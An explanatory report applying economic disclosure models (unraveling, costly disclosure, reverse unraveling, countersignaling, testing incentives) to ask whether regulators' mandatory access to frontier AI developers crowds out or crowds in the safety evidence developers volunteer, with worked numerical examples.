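# How mandatory regulator access to AI developers affects the safety evidence they volunteer

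## The question and the basic disclosure game

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, hold most of the evidence about what those models can do and how they fail. They run the tests, keep the logs and hear about misuse first. Outsiders have seen mainly what developers chose to share. Legislators are now giving regulators powers to demand documents, test models and require audits. In this report, mandatory access means any legal power to obtain safety evidence. Nobody has settled how it affects the evidence that developers volunteer.

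Mandatory access lets a regulator see safety evidence that developers have kept back, but it can also change their reasons for publishing evidence voluntarily. A developer may publish good results partly because customers would otherwise suspect bad ones. If a regulator stands ready to catch bad results, customers are less suspicious and the developer has less reason to publish. A developer that must hand over whatever it finds may also look less hard. But people believe figures more readily when an inspector has checked related ones, so a developer under inspection may gain more from publishing. A fall in voluntary disclosure caused by mandatory access is called crowding out, and a rise is called crowding in. Each of these explanations is plausible on its own, and a model is needed to identify the assumptions each one requires.

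### Kinds of access, and what developers volunteer

A disclosure duty requires a developer to report or publish specified information. For example, the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. An inspection power lets a regulator examine a developer directly, whether or not the developer has reported anything. The same Act allows the European Commission to request documents and to evaluate a model itself. A required audit is an inspection by someone other than the regulator's own staff. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of very large models to hire an independent auditor every year. Under a disclosure duty, the legislator decides in advance what the developer must report, while an inspector or auditor can choose what to examine next based on what they find.

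The argument for such powers is older than most of the laws. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called industry self-regulation an important first step but judged it unlikely to suffice. They wanted regulators to have "visibility" into frontier development through disclosure regimes, monitoring and whistleblower protection, and they discussed supervisory authorities with enforcement powers. Their main reason was that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and a developer may release a model without having detected them. The paper's 24 listed contributors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the case for access came partly from within the industry, though the paper notes that a listed name does not imply agreement with every claim.

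Developers mostly volunteer three kinds of safety evidence. They publish system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. They give outside testers, such as government AI institutes or independent evaluation groups, access to a model before its release. They also publish accounts of incidents in which a model or its safeguards failed. These disclosures are voluntary only while no rule requires them. If a legislature makes system cards compulsory, voluntary disclosure falls by definition when the law takes effect, even though no information is lost. The decline worth worrying about is in material beyond what the rule requires, such as extra tests, early access for outside testers, and reports of incidents just below the reporting threshold.

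It also matters whether the regulator or the public receives the evidence. The public includes customers, investors, independent researchers, journalists and rival developers. A regulator may keep what it obtains confidential, often for good reason, so an inspection power can inform the regulator without informing the public. A developer may also respond by telling the regulator more in private and the public less. The two audiences may disagree about what counts as good news. A high score on a hacking test may attract customers for a security product but alarm officials.

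Three quantities need to be kept separate. Evidence volunteered is what developers share without being required to. Total evidence available also includes what the law requires them to share, so it can rise while the volunteered part falls. For example, if a new duty produces thirty reports and discourages ten that developers would otherwise have volunteered, outsiders gain twenty reports overall. Safety effort is the work a developer puts into making a model less dangerous. A rule can improve the evidence about a hazard without reducing the hazard, and it can also make the hazard worse.

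Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model that last possibility, though their model concerns safety standards and contains no disclosure. A company builds a general-purpose AI model and invests in its safety, then a specialist adapts it for a particular use and adds more safety. The two share the revenue. A small example, worked from the paper's formulas with the revenue split held fixed, shows how a weak rule can do harm. Suppose each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 4, split evenly, and each firm pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. With no rule, each firm adds 1 unit, final safety is 2, and the general company earns 4 minus 1, or 3. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to deliver a safety level of at least 1.6, which is below the level the firms reached without a rule. The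 general company can add nothing and let the specialist meet the floor alone. Final safety then falls from 2 to 1.6, while the general company's earnings rise from 3 to 3.2. The specialist still earns 3.2 minus 2.56, or 0.64, so it stays in business.

Laufer and colleagues find this effect across a wide range of settings, and also that well-placed floors on both firms can raise safety and leave both better off. In one numerical case with three specialists, a floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three domains, and adding a floor of 0.8 on the general company prevented that. These results don't show whether firms disclose more or less, but they do mean that a count of published evidence is a poor measure of safety.

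### Verifiable evidence

The disclosure models relevant here assume that the party holding evidence can withhold it but cannot forge it. Economists call such evidence verifiable, or hard. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) surveys "persuasion games", in which an interested party supplies verifiable evidence to influence a decision. The standard illustration comes from *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981). A diamond seller's claim about a stone's weight is verifiable because anyone can weigh the stone, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is not, because "best" has no agreed definition. A claim may be vague as long as it is true, so the seller of a one-ounce diamond may say that it weighs at least half an ounce, or may say nothing.

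Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models the same situation with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman may report or conceal each piece but cannot misreport any. Milgrom mentions a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator as another instance of the game, so in that respect the game applies to AI developers with little change.

Applying the basic disclosure game to AI stretches its notion of evidence. An AI test log records the model version, the questions, the outputs and the scoring method. An outsider with access to the model can rerun the test and compare results, so the log is hard evidence that this model got this score under these conditions. But a regulator or a worried citizen usually wants to know whether the model could help someone do serious damage if that person tried hard. How well the log answers that question depends on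 two decisions by the developer.

Developers can choose which test results to report. In Milgrom's model of this kind of selection, a salesman holds N observations and the buyer can take in only k of them. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favorable, and the buyer, who knows this, assumes that every unreported observation is no better than the worst reported one. Selection misleads the buyer only to a limited extent, because the buyer knows N and can discount the reported results accordingly. A buyer who doesn't know N has to guess how much to discount. If results are spread evenly between 0 and 1 by chance alone, the best of two tests averages 0.67 and the best of ten averages 0.91. A reader who sees a single reported score of 0.91 can't tell whether the model is good or the developer ran ten tests and reported only the best.

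The developer's other decision is how much effort to put into elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools or additional training that bring out what a model can do. Weak elicitation tends to produce low scores, which are the reassuring ones on a test for dangerous capabilities. A developer can therefore make a half-hearted attempt and publish the full log without falsifying anything. In principle, the developer can document its effort by publishing the prompts it tried and the computing power it used, and a skeptical reader can assume little effort wherever the report omits these details. But no document can establish that a better attempt would also have failed, because nobody knows what the best attempt is.

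Grossman offers a partial solution for claims of this kind. If a buyer cannot verify quality but can observe a breakdown, the seller can guarantee against breakdown, which gives the buyer assurance that a statement about quality could not. A developer could similarly accept liability for specified failures of its safeguards, but this would work only for harms that someone can trace to the model and that the developer could afford to pay for.

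AI test results therefore meet the definition only in a narrow sense, because they are verifiable as records of what happened in a test but much less verifiable as claims about what a model cannot do. The game below treats a developer's result as a single verifiable number, which overstates how verifiable real test results are.

### Unraveling

In the basic game, five developers each hold one test result. Each result has a score from 0 (alarming) to 1 (as reassuring as possible), and the five scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Outsiders know that every developer has a result and know the five scores, but not which developer has which score. Each developer wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible. Outsiders judge a developer that publishes its result by its own score, and one that stays silent by the average score of all the silent developers (the "silent pool").

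If all five are silent, outsiders assign each of them 0.5. The developers with 0.7 and 0.9 can do better by publishing, so they publish. That leaves 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in the silent pool, with an average of 0.3, so the developer with 0.5 now loses by staying silent and publishes too. The average drops to 0.2, and the developer with 0.3 publishes. Only the worst developer remains silent, so outsiders know it has 0.1. Economists call this unraveling.

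The rounds only help explain the argument, and disclosure doesn't have to happen in stages. In any silent group whose results differ, at least one member has a result above the group's average and would rather publish it. Grossman shows that the argument also holds for a single seller. In his example, the seller offers boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. In both cases, the buyer assumes the worst that fits the seller's statement or silence, because the seller could truthfully have claimed more if the box held more.

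Milgrom proves the general result with a short argument that he credits in essence to earlier work by Grossman. Every seller can choose full disclosure, so no seller ends up with a lower valuation than the truth supports. Buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so if no valuation is below the truth, none can be above it either, and a seller gains nothing by being silent or vague.

Grossman builds his model to find out what a law compelling sellers to disclose information adds to a law against lying. The result implies that it adds nothing in this setting, so a regulator who took the game literally would want an anti-fraud statute and no access powers.

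That conclusion depends on three conditions, and the most easily overlooked is that the audience must respond. Milgrom points out that the game also has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman, knowing this, reports nothing useful. He rules it out as unreasonable because a buyer who saw precise evidence would want to use it. Members of the public reading about AI tests may be closer to this case than a diamond buyer is. Many customers will not notice that a system card lacks a section on some hazard, and an omission that nobody notices doesn't hurt the developer. A regulator with specialist staff is more likely to notice, so unraveling should work better with that audience.

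The remaining conditions are that disclosure is free and that outsiders know the developer has a result to disclose. Economists have separately modeled what happens when each condition fails.

### When disclosure is costly

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, disclosure is costly to the firm. The usual interpretation is a proprietary cost, meaning that a rival learns something useful from what the firm publishes. Frontier developers face that cost, and some face another that few ordinary firms have, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous task may help someone carry out that task.

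Suppose results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and publishing has a cost c, measured in the same units as outsiders' opinion. Developers publish results above some level x, called the disclosure threshold, so the results of those who stay silent average x/2. A developer at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing, which yields x − c, and silence, which yields x/2, so x equals 2c. With a cost of 0.1, developers below 0.2 stay silent and outsiders value them at 0.1. Zhu notes in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of lecture slides on the model, that the cost may shrink as information ages, which lowers the threshold and could explain why firms report some news late. In the example, a developer with a result of 0.15 stays silent while the cost is 0.1 and publishes once it drops to 0.05. A developer who describes a weakness only after fixing it may likewise have waited for the cost of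 publishing to fall.

Outsiders in this model know that a silent developer has a result and that it is below 0.2. They are not seriously misled, but they don't know the exact result.

Raising the cost of disclosure can lead to more disclosure when readers interpret reports imperfectly. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) adds this assumption to the model with costly disclosure. A firm barely good enough to publish then benefits because readers partly confuse it with the better firms that also published. Slightly worse firms want the same benefit, and if the cost is small, unraveling continues until every firm publishes. At higher costs the model has two equilibria, and in the one with more disclosure, a rise in cost increases disclosure further. The marginal firm needs a larger gain to cover the larger cost, and the firm that gets this gain is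 a worse one, because silence would mark it as one of the very worst. People certainly read AI test reports imperfectly too, so the common claim that higher costs always reduce publication deserves some caution, at least for audiences that already expect developers to publish.

Bertomeu and colleagues also report that there is a single equilibrium when the only obstacle to disclosure is outsiders' uncertainty about whether the firm has information. That makes the uncertainty model the more reliable one to build on.

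### When outsiders cannot tell whether there is a result

The most demanding assumption in Milgrom's proof, as he acknowledged, is that the buyer can check both the product data and the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested, but did not develop, a model in which the buyer does not know how many observations the salesman has. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked a closely related question: why do managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without helping any rival? His answer, which Jung and Kwon (1988) developed further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, was that if some managers have nothing to report and cannot prove it, a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

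AI developers are often in that position. A developer may have skipped a test, or run it and obtained nothing usable. If it says it has no results, outsiders cannot verify the claim, so they cannot tell whether it has none or is withholding bad ones. Outsiders can be fairly sure that someone tested a large company's flagship model for hacking and for help with biological weapons, because those tests are standard. They can be much less sure that tests were run when the model is used only inside the company, the developer is small, or the hazard is unfamiliar.

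In the base example, a developer's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability p, the developer has no result. The example treats this as chance, although running a test is in fact a decision. Disclosure costs nothing. If a developer publishes its result, outsiders value it at that result, and if it stays silent, they value it at the average quality of all silent developers.

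Silence earns every developer the same opinion, so a developer with a result publishes whenever the result is better than that opinion. There must therefore be a threshold x. The silent pool has two parts. Developers with no result make up a share p of all developers, and their average quality is 1/2, since having no result says nothing about how safe the model is. Developers who hide a result make up a share (1 − p)x, and their average is x/2. The average over the whole pool is

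[p/2 + (1 − p)x²/2] ÷ [p + (1 − p)x].

A developer exactly at the threshold is indifferent between publishing and silence, so this average equals x. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

(1 − p)x² + 2px − p = 0,

and the positive solution is

x = (√p − p)/(1 − p).

Franke and Simons (2023) obtain the same formula in *Enforcement and disclosure*, for the special case of their model in which no compulsory rule applies.

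With p = 0.25 the threshold is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or 1/3. If everyone is silent, the opinion of silence is 0.5, and developers with results above 0.5 publish. Those still silent average 0.35, so developers with results between 0.35 and 0.5 publish as well. The new average is about 0.334, and it hardly changes in the next round. In the five-developer case, each disclosure clearly lowered the average of those still silent. Here the unraveling slows and stops because the quarter of developers with nothing to report always stay silent, and their average of 1/2 raises the opinion of everyone who is silent.

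At the threshold of 1/3, half of all developers publish, a quarter have no result, and a quarter conceal a result below 1/3. A silent developer is therefore as likely to be concealing a result as to have none. Outsiders value it at 1/3, midway between the 1/2 they would assign to a developer known to have no result and the 1/6 that concealed results average. This value is correct on average but wrong for nearly every silent developer. It is too low for one that has no result and too high for one concealing a result of 0.05.

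The formula simplifies to √p/(1 + √p), and the share of developers who are silent comes to exactly √p. That square root means a small amount of honest ignorance gives cover to a great deal of concealment:

| Chance of having no result (p) | Disclosure threshold | Share silent | Share hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.04 | 0.17 | 20% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 50% | 25% |
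| 0.49 | 0.41 | 70% | 21% |
| 0.81 | 0.47 | 90% | 9% |

When only one developer in a hundred lacks a result, nine in a hundred hide one. Concealment peaks at p = 0.25 and then declines, because fewer and fewer developers have anything to conceal. (The numbers depend on the even spread of results. The existence of a threshold does not.)

Hidden results can still come to light without any legal power. Jung and Kwon observe that outsiders can sometimes infer afterwards that managers had withheld information, because investors learn some bad news on their own and the managers then release figures to show that things are not as bad as feared. The same happens in the base example when a developer has a result of 0.25 and stays silent because the threshold is 1/3. If independent researchers then establish that no model of this type can have a result above 0.6, the scale shrinks in proportion and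 the threshold falls to 0.2. The developer now publishes its 0.25, which reveals that it had the figure all along. On this account, outside research leads developers to publish evidence they would otherwise withhold, because it makes silence worse for them.

In the base example, the threshold equals outsiders' opinion of a silent developer. Bad news from outside lowered it. Anything that raises it, such as a reason to think the worst developers are no longer among the silent ones, makes developers with middling results stop publishing.

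## The case that inspection makes silence safer

Mandatory access can give outsiders a reason to think better of silent developers. If a regulator compels the developers with the worst results to report them, or finds the results itself, the developers that remain silent have better results on average. Outsiders who know that an inspector has looked and found nothing therefore have a higher opinion of a silent developer than they used to. This rise in their opinion is called the confidence effect. A developer whose results are only slightly better than what outsiders used to assume about silent developers now does better by saying nothing, so it stops publishing. Developers with excellent results keep publishing, because outsiders would still underrate them if they stayed silent.

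The argument holds only if the regulator removes the worst developers from the group that publishes nothing, or at least improves them. Outsiders would also have to notice this and judge silence less harshly, and developers would have to be publishing mainly because of what outsiders would otherwise think.

### A duty to report bad results

Franke and Simons formalize the argument by adding a disclosure duty to the model in which outsiders cannot tell whether a firm has any information. Firms must disclose any value below a level A but may stay silent above it. Accounting rules often work this way, since a company must write down an asset that has lost value but need not announce a gain in another. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is similarly one-sided.

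Firms can break the rule, but one that hides a value v below A is detected with probability q(A − v)/A, so firms with the lowest values are the most likely to be caught. If caught, a firm must publish v and pay a penalty of ρ times the amount by which silence had inflated its valuation. When q and ρ both equal 1, detection is as likely as the model allows and the penalty equals that inflation.

In the base example, a quarter of developers have no result (p = 0.25). Suppose the law requires anyone with a result below 0.2 to report it. Outsiders then value a silent developer at about 0.39. A developer with a result of 0.05 has a 75% chance of being detected if it hides the result. Its expected payoff is −0.12 from hiding and 0.05 from reporting, so it reports. A developer with a result of 0.15 has only a 25% chance of being detected. Its expected payoff is about 0.27 from hiding and 0.15 from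 reporting, so it hides the result illegally. The two payoffs are equal at a result of 0.1, where the chance of detection is 50%.

Developers with results therefore fall into three groups. Those below 0.1 comply with the duty and report. Those between 0.1 and 0.39 stay silent, which is illegal up to 0.2 and legal above it. Those above 0.39 volunteer their results. Without the duty, the voluntary threshold was 0.333, so the duty leads developers between 0.333 and 0.39 to stop publishing even though it doesn't apply to them.

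The effect is larger when enforcement is perfect. The silent pool then contains the developers with no result and those with results between A and the threshold x, and the average over the pool must again equal x:

[p/2 + (1 − p)(x² − A²)/2] ÷ [p + (1 − p)(x − A)] = x.

With p = 0.25 and A = 0.2, x is 0.424. The table compares the three regimes. "Informed" developers are those that have a result. The average error is the gap between a developer's true quality and outsiders' valuation of it, averaged over all developers.

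| | No duty | Imperfect enforcement | Perfect enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary threshold | 0.333 | 0.391 | 0.424 |
| Informed developers who volunteer | 67% | 61% | 58% |
| Informed developers who report under the duty | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Informed developers who stay silent | 33% | 29% | 22% |
| All developers still silent after detection | 50% | 45% | 42% |
| Average error | 0.111 | 0.092 | 0.083 |

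Franke and Simons also show that a higher chance of detection increases compliance more than a heavier penalty does. A heavier penalty affects only firms that enforcers detect, while better detection also changes how many they detect. If q starts at 0.6 in the example, developers comply up to 0.033. Raising q by a third raises that limit to 0.075, while raising the penalty by a third raises it only to 0.057. Any change that improves compliance also improves the opinion of firms that stay silent, so fewer volunteer. But if enforcers sometimes mistakenly punished firms that were entitled to stay silent, silence would be riskier and more firms would volunteer.

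### Fewer volunteers, but less silence

Moving from no duty to a perfectly enforced one reduces voluntary disclosure by 9 percentage points and raises compulsory reporting by 20, so total evidence increases. In an extreme case, the duty covers every result below 0.5 and enforcement is perfect. Only developers with no result can then benefit from silence, so outsiders value silent developers at 0.5, and every developer with a better result publishes. Volunteers fall from 67% of informed developers to 50%, the lowest figure in any version of the example, but outsiders see every result. Someone who counted only voluntary disclosures would see this as severe crowding out.

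Franke and Simons nevertheless conclude that stronger enforcement makes an economy less transparent overall. They base this on a numerical illustration of the share of firms still silent after enforcement, but the formula behind it appears to contain a slip. In calculating the size of the group that hides results illegally, it multiplies by the width of that group's range twice, while their expression for the average value of a silent firm counts the width once. The double counting makes the group look far too small, so the growth in legal silence outweighs the fall in illegal silence. With the extra factor removed, the silent share falls as detection improves, both in the example above and at the settings the paper uses (a tenth of firms uninformed and a penalty equal to the gain). The rise in the voluntary threshold doesn't depend on that formula.

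Their other main finding, that outsiders' valuations become more accurate on average, also holds. The developers who stop publishing have middling results, and outsiders misjudge them by less than 0.1. But outsiders had been overrating the developers who start reporting, whose results are terrible, by as much as 0.33.

All of this assumes that the public sees the compulsory reports. If the regulator keeps the reports private and does nothing else, the public still sees the worst developers as silent. It has no reason to change its opinion of silence, and the threshold stays at 0.333. Developers volunteer less evidence if the regulator acts on the reports without publishing them. Suppose it makes every developer with a result below 0.2 improve its model until the result is 0.2. The same pool calculation then gives a threshold of about 0.363. The share of informed developers who volunteer falls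 from 67% to 64%, and the public gets no compulsory reports to make up for the loss, although the worst models are safer than before.

Silent developers above the level A gain from a duty that doesn't apply to them, because outsiders' opinion of them rises from 0.333 to as much as 0.424. Franke and Simons use this to explain why firms might support regulation. Legally silent firms would vote to raise A a little, while firms that are hiding results would vote against it. In the example with imperfect enforcement, the two sides balance when A is about 0.27. Stronger enforcement leaves fewer opponents, so firms will accept a higher level. On this account, an AI developer with unremarkable results has a selfish reason to back a strict rule aimed at the worst results.

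### When the regulator publishes its own test

A regulator can test firms itself and publish the results instead of demanding reports. Published results can make the best firms the first to stop volunteering evidence, whereas in the duty model those firms always keep volunteering it.

Quigley and Walther (2017), in *Inside and outside information*, study a bank that might face a run. Investors leave their money in only if they expect the quality of the bank's assets to meet a certain minimum. The bank can publish verifiable evidence of its quality at a small cost, but it must decide whether to do so before the regulator announces the result of a stress test, which is informative but imprecise.

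In an example with invented numbers, bank quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the bar is 0.6. Publishing costs a tenth of what a bank gains by avoiding a run. The test result equals the bank's true quality plus an error that is equally likely to take any value up to some maximum in either direction. With no test, investors expect a quality of only 0.5 from a bank they know nothing about, so unraveling occurs and every bank above 0.6 publishes, which is 40% of banks.

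Suppose the maximum error is 0.25. If every bank above 0.6 publishes, investors presume that a silent bank is below 0.6 unless it scores above 0.85 on the test, which no bank below 0.6 could do. A bank of quality 1 would fall short of 0.85 a fifth of the time. Publishing costs only a tenth, so the bank publishes.

If the regulator improves the test slightly, cutting the maximum error to 0.22, a silent bank needs a result of 0.82 to be cleared. The best bank would fall short only 9% of the time, so it prefers to stay silent and save the cost of publishing. At first only banks above 0.996 do this. But investors now know that a few silent banks are excellent, so a result of 0.778 is enough to reassure them, and banks above 0.954 go silent too. This repeats until every bank above 0.843 is silent and a result of 0.667 is enough. Only banks between 0.6 and 0.843 still publish, and they make up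 24% of the total.

Quigley and Walther call this reverse unraveling. In the illustration, a small improvement in the regulator's test eliminates two-fifths of voluntary disclosures, and they prove that such jumps are a general feature of their model. Even with the less precise test, the model has a second equilibrium in which the strongest banks stay silent. Every bank is at least as well off in this equilibrium as in the first, and Quigley and Walther expect it to prevail.

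For AI, the equivalent would be a government institute that publishes its own evaluation of each frontier model. A developer confident of a good evaluation would have less reason to publish its own tests. How far this applies depends on details that are easy to check in a given case. The bank commits itself before it knows the regulator's result, but a developer that can wait for the government's findings can respond to an unluckily poor result with its own evidence, which gives strong developers more reason to publish. Strong firms stop publishing when being seen as the best is worth little more than being seen as acceptable, as with a developer that only needs permission to release a model. If customers pay a premium for the safest model, the best developers keep publishing. When disclosure is already partial, Quigley and Walther find that a more precise test tends to reduce it if the audience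 starts out pessimistic and can increase it if the audience starts out optimistic.

The published version, *Inside and Outside Information* (2024), concludes that the regulator should aim for "public speech and private silence", using tests that give insiders an incentive to stay quiet. In the earlier draft's main model, every bank is solvent and a run destroys value, so silence can help by keeping investors from identifying the weak banks with certainty. In the illustration, a bank of quality 0.55 always suffers a run when all the strong banks publish, but survives about 23% of the time when the strongest stay silent.

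That recommendation doesn't transfer easily to AI, because customers who abandon an unsafe model usually prevent harm, whereas investors who abandon a solvent bank cause it. Quigley and Walther treat the used-car market as a case where full transparency is best, and there they advise the regulator not to crowd out sellers' disclosures, even if that means publishing very little. AI safety looks more like the used-car case, so a regulator would have to weigh the value of its published tests against the evidence that strong developers might stop providing.

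### Silence as a display of confidence

In the bank model the strongest stay silent because publishing costs something, but they may do so even when publishing is free. *Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) calls this countersignaling. In its example, a job applicant can mention her good grades, and the interviewer also hears from a former boss. Average and excellent workers have good grades, and poor workers do not. The boss always praises excellent workers, never praises poor ones, and praises average ones half the time.

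Suppose poor, average and excellent workers are worth 400, 700 and 900 to an employer, and there are as many poor workers as excellent ones. Interviewers believe that only average workers mention their grades. An average worker gets 700 by mentioning them. If she keeps quiet, she is equally likely to be taken for a poor worker or an excellent one, which is worth 650 on average, so she mentions them. An excellent worker can count on praise from her boss, so she gets 900 by keeping quiet, whereas mentioning her grades would mark her as average and get her only 700. The interviewers' belief is therefore correct.

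In this setting the excellent worker would lose by disclosing good news. A strong AI developer could similarly worry that a long defense of its model's safety would make it look anxious when the inspector's report is about to come out. Weak and strong developers would then both stay silent, and outsiders would depend entirely on the inspector to tell them apart.

The inspector would have to be fairly reliable. If the boss's verdict is wrong a quarter of the time for poor and excellent workers alike, Feltovich and colleagues calculate that excellent workers still prefer silence, but only narrowly, with an expected payoff of 712.5 against 700 for mentioning their grades. At an error rate of 30%, the payoff from silence falls to 690, so they mention their grades. AI evaluations whose results depend heavily on how hard the evaluator tries could easily be too noisy to make silence the better choice.

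Some evidence suggests that people can learn to act this way. In 1995 Feltovich and colleagues ran an experiment with two games that differed only in whether the audience received extra, noisy information about the senders. Subjects played both games almost the same way at first, but over time high-quality senders often withheld the signal in the game with the extra information and almost never did in the other. This supports the logic in a laboratory game with three types of sender and one yes-or-no signal. It is weak evidence about companies, whose lawyers, engineers and marketing staff may all have different reasons for publishing.

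### Who reads the silence

These models concern investors, banks and job applicants, so applying them to AI developers is an inference. Its weakest step is probably the assumption that outsiders scrutinize silence. An investor who misprices a bank loses money, but someone who misjudges an AI developer's silence about one hazard will usually notice no consequence. The confidence effect requires outsiders to know which developers are silent, that a regulator could have caught the bad ones, and roughly how good it is at catching them.

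The effect is smaller when only part of the audience draws conclusions from silence. Suppose that, in the base example, half of a developer's audience reasons as before, while the other half never thinks about silence and rates any silent developer at 0.5. With no duty, the voluntary threshold is then 0.419 instead of 0.333, because silent developers are rated higher to begin with. Perfect enforcement of a duty below 0.2 raises the threshold to 0.463, an increase of about 0.04, which is roughly half the increase with a fully attentive audience. If nobody paid attention to silence, the threshold would be 0.5 with or without the duty. This kind of crowding out is a danger only where silence was lowering developers' ratings, so anyone who doubts that unraveling ever worked for AI should doubt this argument too.

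Sophisticated audiences may also judge silence less harshly than the basic game implies. UCLA Anderson Review describes a model by Jonathan Libgober, Beatrice Michaeli and Elyashiv Wiedman in which investors are unsure whether third-party news is relevant to a firm. In that model, managers sometimes withhold good news and sometimes disclose bad news, and investors do not always infer the worst from silence. Readers of a government evaluation of an AI model often face the same uncertainty, since they may not know whether a result on one benchmark bears on the use they care about.

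The confidence effect is most plausible for a developer's professional audiences. Large corporate customers, insurers and investors have staff who can find out what a regulator checks, and they may well accept the absence of enforcement action in place of the developer's own evidence. Independent researchers, however, want test details they can build on, which a regulator's silence about a developer doesn't provide.

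### Whether the lost disclosure is a loss

Some economists think unregulated firms disclose too much. Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue (2021), in *Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure*, find that a well-designed duty to report bad news replaces excessive voluntary disclosure, which they consider a benefit. Xue (2019) explains the reasoning in a chapter of *Essays on mandatory disclosure and enforcement* based on the joint work. A seller who publishes good news gets a better price but makes silent sellers look worse. Buyers are right on average, so the average price across all sellers is the same whatever anyone discloses. If disclosure costs money and the information has no other use, that money is wasted, and the most efficient law is the one that results in the least disclosure.

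A duty to disclose can make silence safer because buyers then think better of sellers who stay silent. In the earlier example with evenly spread results and a disclosure cost of 0.1, sellers below 0.2 stay silent and 80% disclose. If a law compels those below 0.1 to disclose, the silent sellers are those between 0.1 and 0.3. The total disclosing is still 80%, but 10% are compelled and only 70% volunteer, so each compelled disclosure has replaced a voluntary one.

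When results follow a bell curve, terrible ones are rare but greatly lower buyers' opinion of silent sellers, while middling ones are common. Solving Xue's equations for a disclosure cost of one standard deviation gives a law that compels roughly the worst 5.5% of sellers to disclose. Voluntary disclosure falls from 31.5% of sellers to 23.4%, and total disclosure falls from 31.5% to about 29%. In this case the duty reduces the total amount of information, which is its purpose in the model.

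The result rests on strong assumptions: that enforcement is perfect, that only the sellers' surplus counts, and that disclosure costs are a loss to society as a whole. The last is partly true of AI, because reports that merely reassure customers take up staff time and some detailed reports create a risk of misuse. Losing such reports may do little harm.

Information clearly has other uses, contrary to the assumption. Other developers can learn from a published failure, researchers can check a method, and governments can plan for a capability before it spreads. Xue's second chapter allows information to improve investment and liquidation decisions, and still finds that the best law compels disclosure of bad news below a threshold. But this doesn't mean the voluntary disclosures a law displaces are worthless.

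The models also understate what outsiders lose when an AI developer stops publishing, because they reduce a report to one number. In the example with perfect enforcement, outsiders no longer see results between 0.333 and 0.424, but their estimate of each is nearly right. A system card also describes which tests the developer ran, how hard it tried to bring out dangerous behavior and what went wrong. Outsiders can't learn any of that from a rough estimate of the developer's overall quality.

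## The case that compulsory reporting discourages testing

The confidence effect changes how much developers publish of what they already know, but a duty to report can also change how much they find out. A developer that may hide bad results gains when a test goes well and loses little when it goes badly, because outsiders can't tell whether it hid the result or never ran the test. A developer that must report whatever it finds faces the full consequences of a bad result, so testing is worth less to it and it skips some tests it would otherwise have run. Unlike a hidden test, a skipped test leaves no log for a regulator to demand.

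### When a seller would rather not know

The argument holds even if tests are free. Under that assumption, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reach what they call a paradoxical result, that a seller fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers don't believe a seller who claims not to have run a free test. They assume that it ran the test and disliked the result, and this suspicion pushes the seller to test and publish. If the law compels sellers to disclose what they know, and buyers trust the law to work, buyers infer that a silent seller hasn't tested. A seller that prefers to keep everyone ignorant of its product's quality can then skip the test without arousing suspicion.

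Less testing is not always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that makes the thing sold more valuable from mere foreknowledge. He concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should be required to disclose what they know. Buyers, however, may need the freedom to stay silent, or they won't look for useful information. As in Xue's account of disclosure costs, some spending on tests only shifts income from one seller to another.

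Shavell assumes that buyer and seller know equally little before the test. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, drop that assumption. In their example, homeowners have some idea of whether there is water under their houses and could hire a surveyor to find out. If they must show the report to any buyer, owners who think water is unlikely hire a surveyor so that buyers don't mistake their houses for worse ones, while owners who think it is likely don't. Those owners most need a survey when its purpose is to find damage so that it can be repaired.

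Many AI safety tests are useful because they find problems that someone can fix. A developer whose engineers have already seen worrying behavior has the most to lose from a formal test with a reportable result. Bar-Gill and Porat still prefer compulsory disclosure in their basic model, where only the buyer can make repairs and a seller who may stay silent never passes on bad news. But voluntary disclosure can do better when sellers can make improvements before the sale, and AI developers can usually change their own models.

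*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that a duty to disclose can be self-defeating because it can lead firms to test less. Each firm in the model makes a different product, doesn't know how harmful it is, and can pay to find out for certain.

An example built on their setup shows how the duty can discourage testing. Customers' valuations of a product are spread evenly from 0 to 1, before subtracting the harm they expect. The product costs nothing to make, and its harm is equally likely to be 0 or 0.8. At the most profitable price in each case, the firm earns 0.25 if customers know the harm is 0, 0.01 if they know it is 0.8, and 0.09 if nobody knows. Everyone knows that a test costs 0.05.

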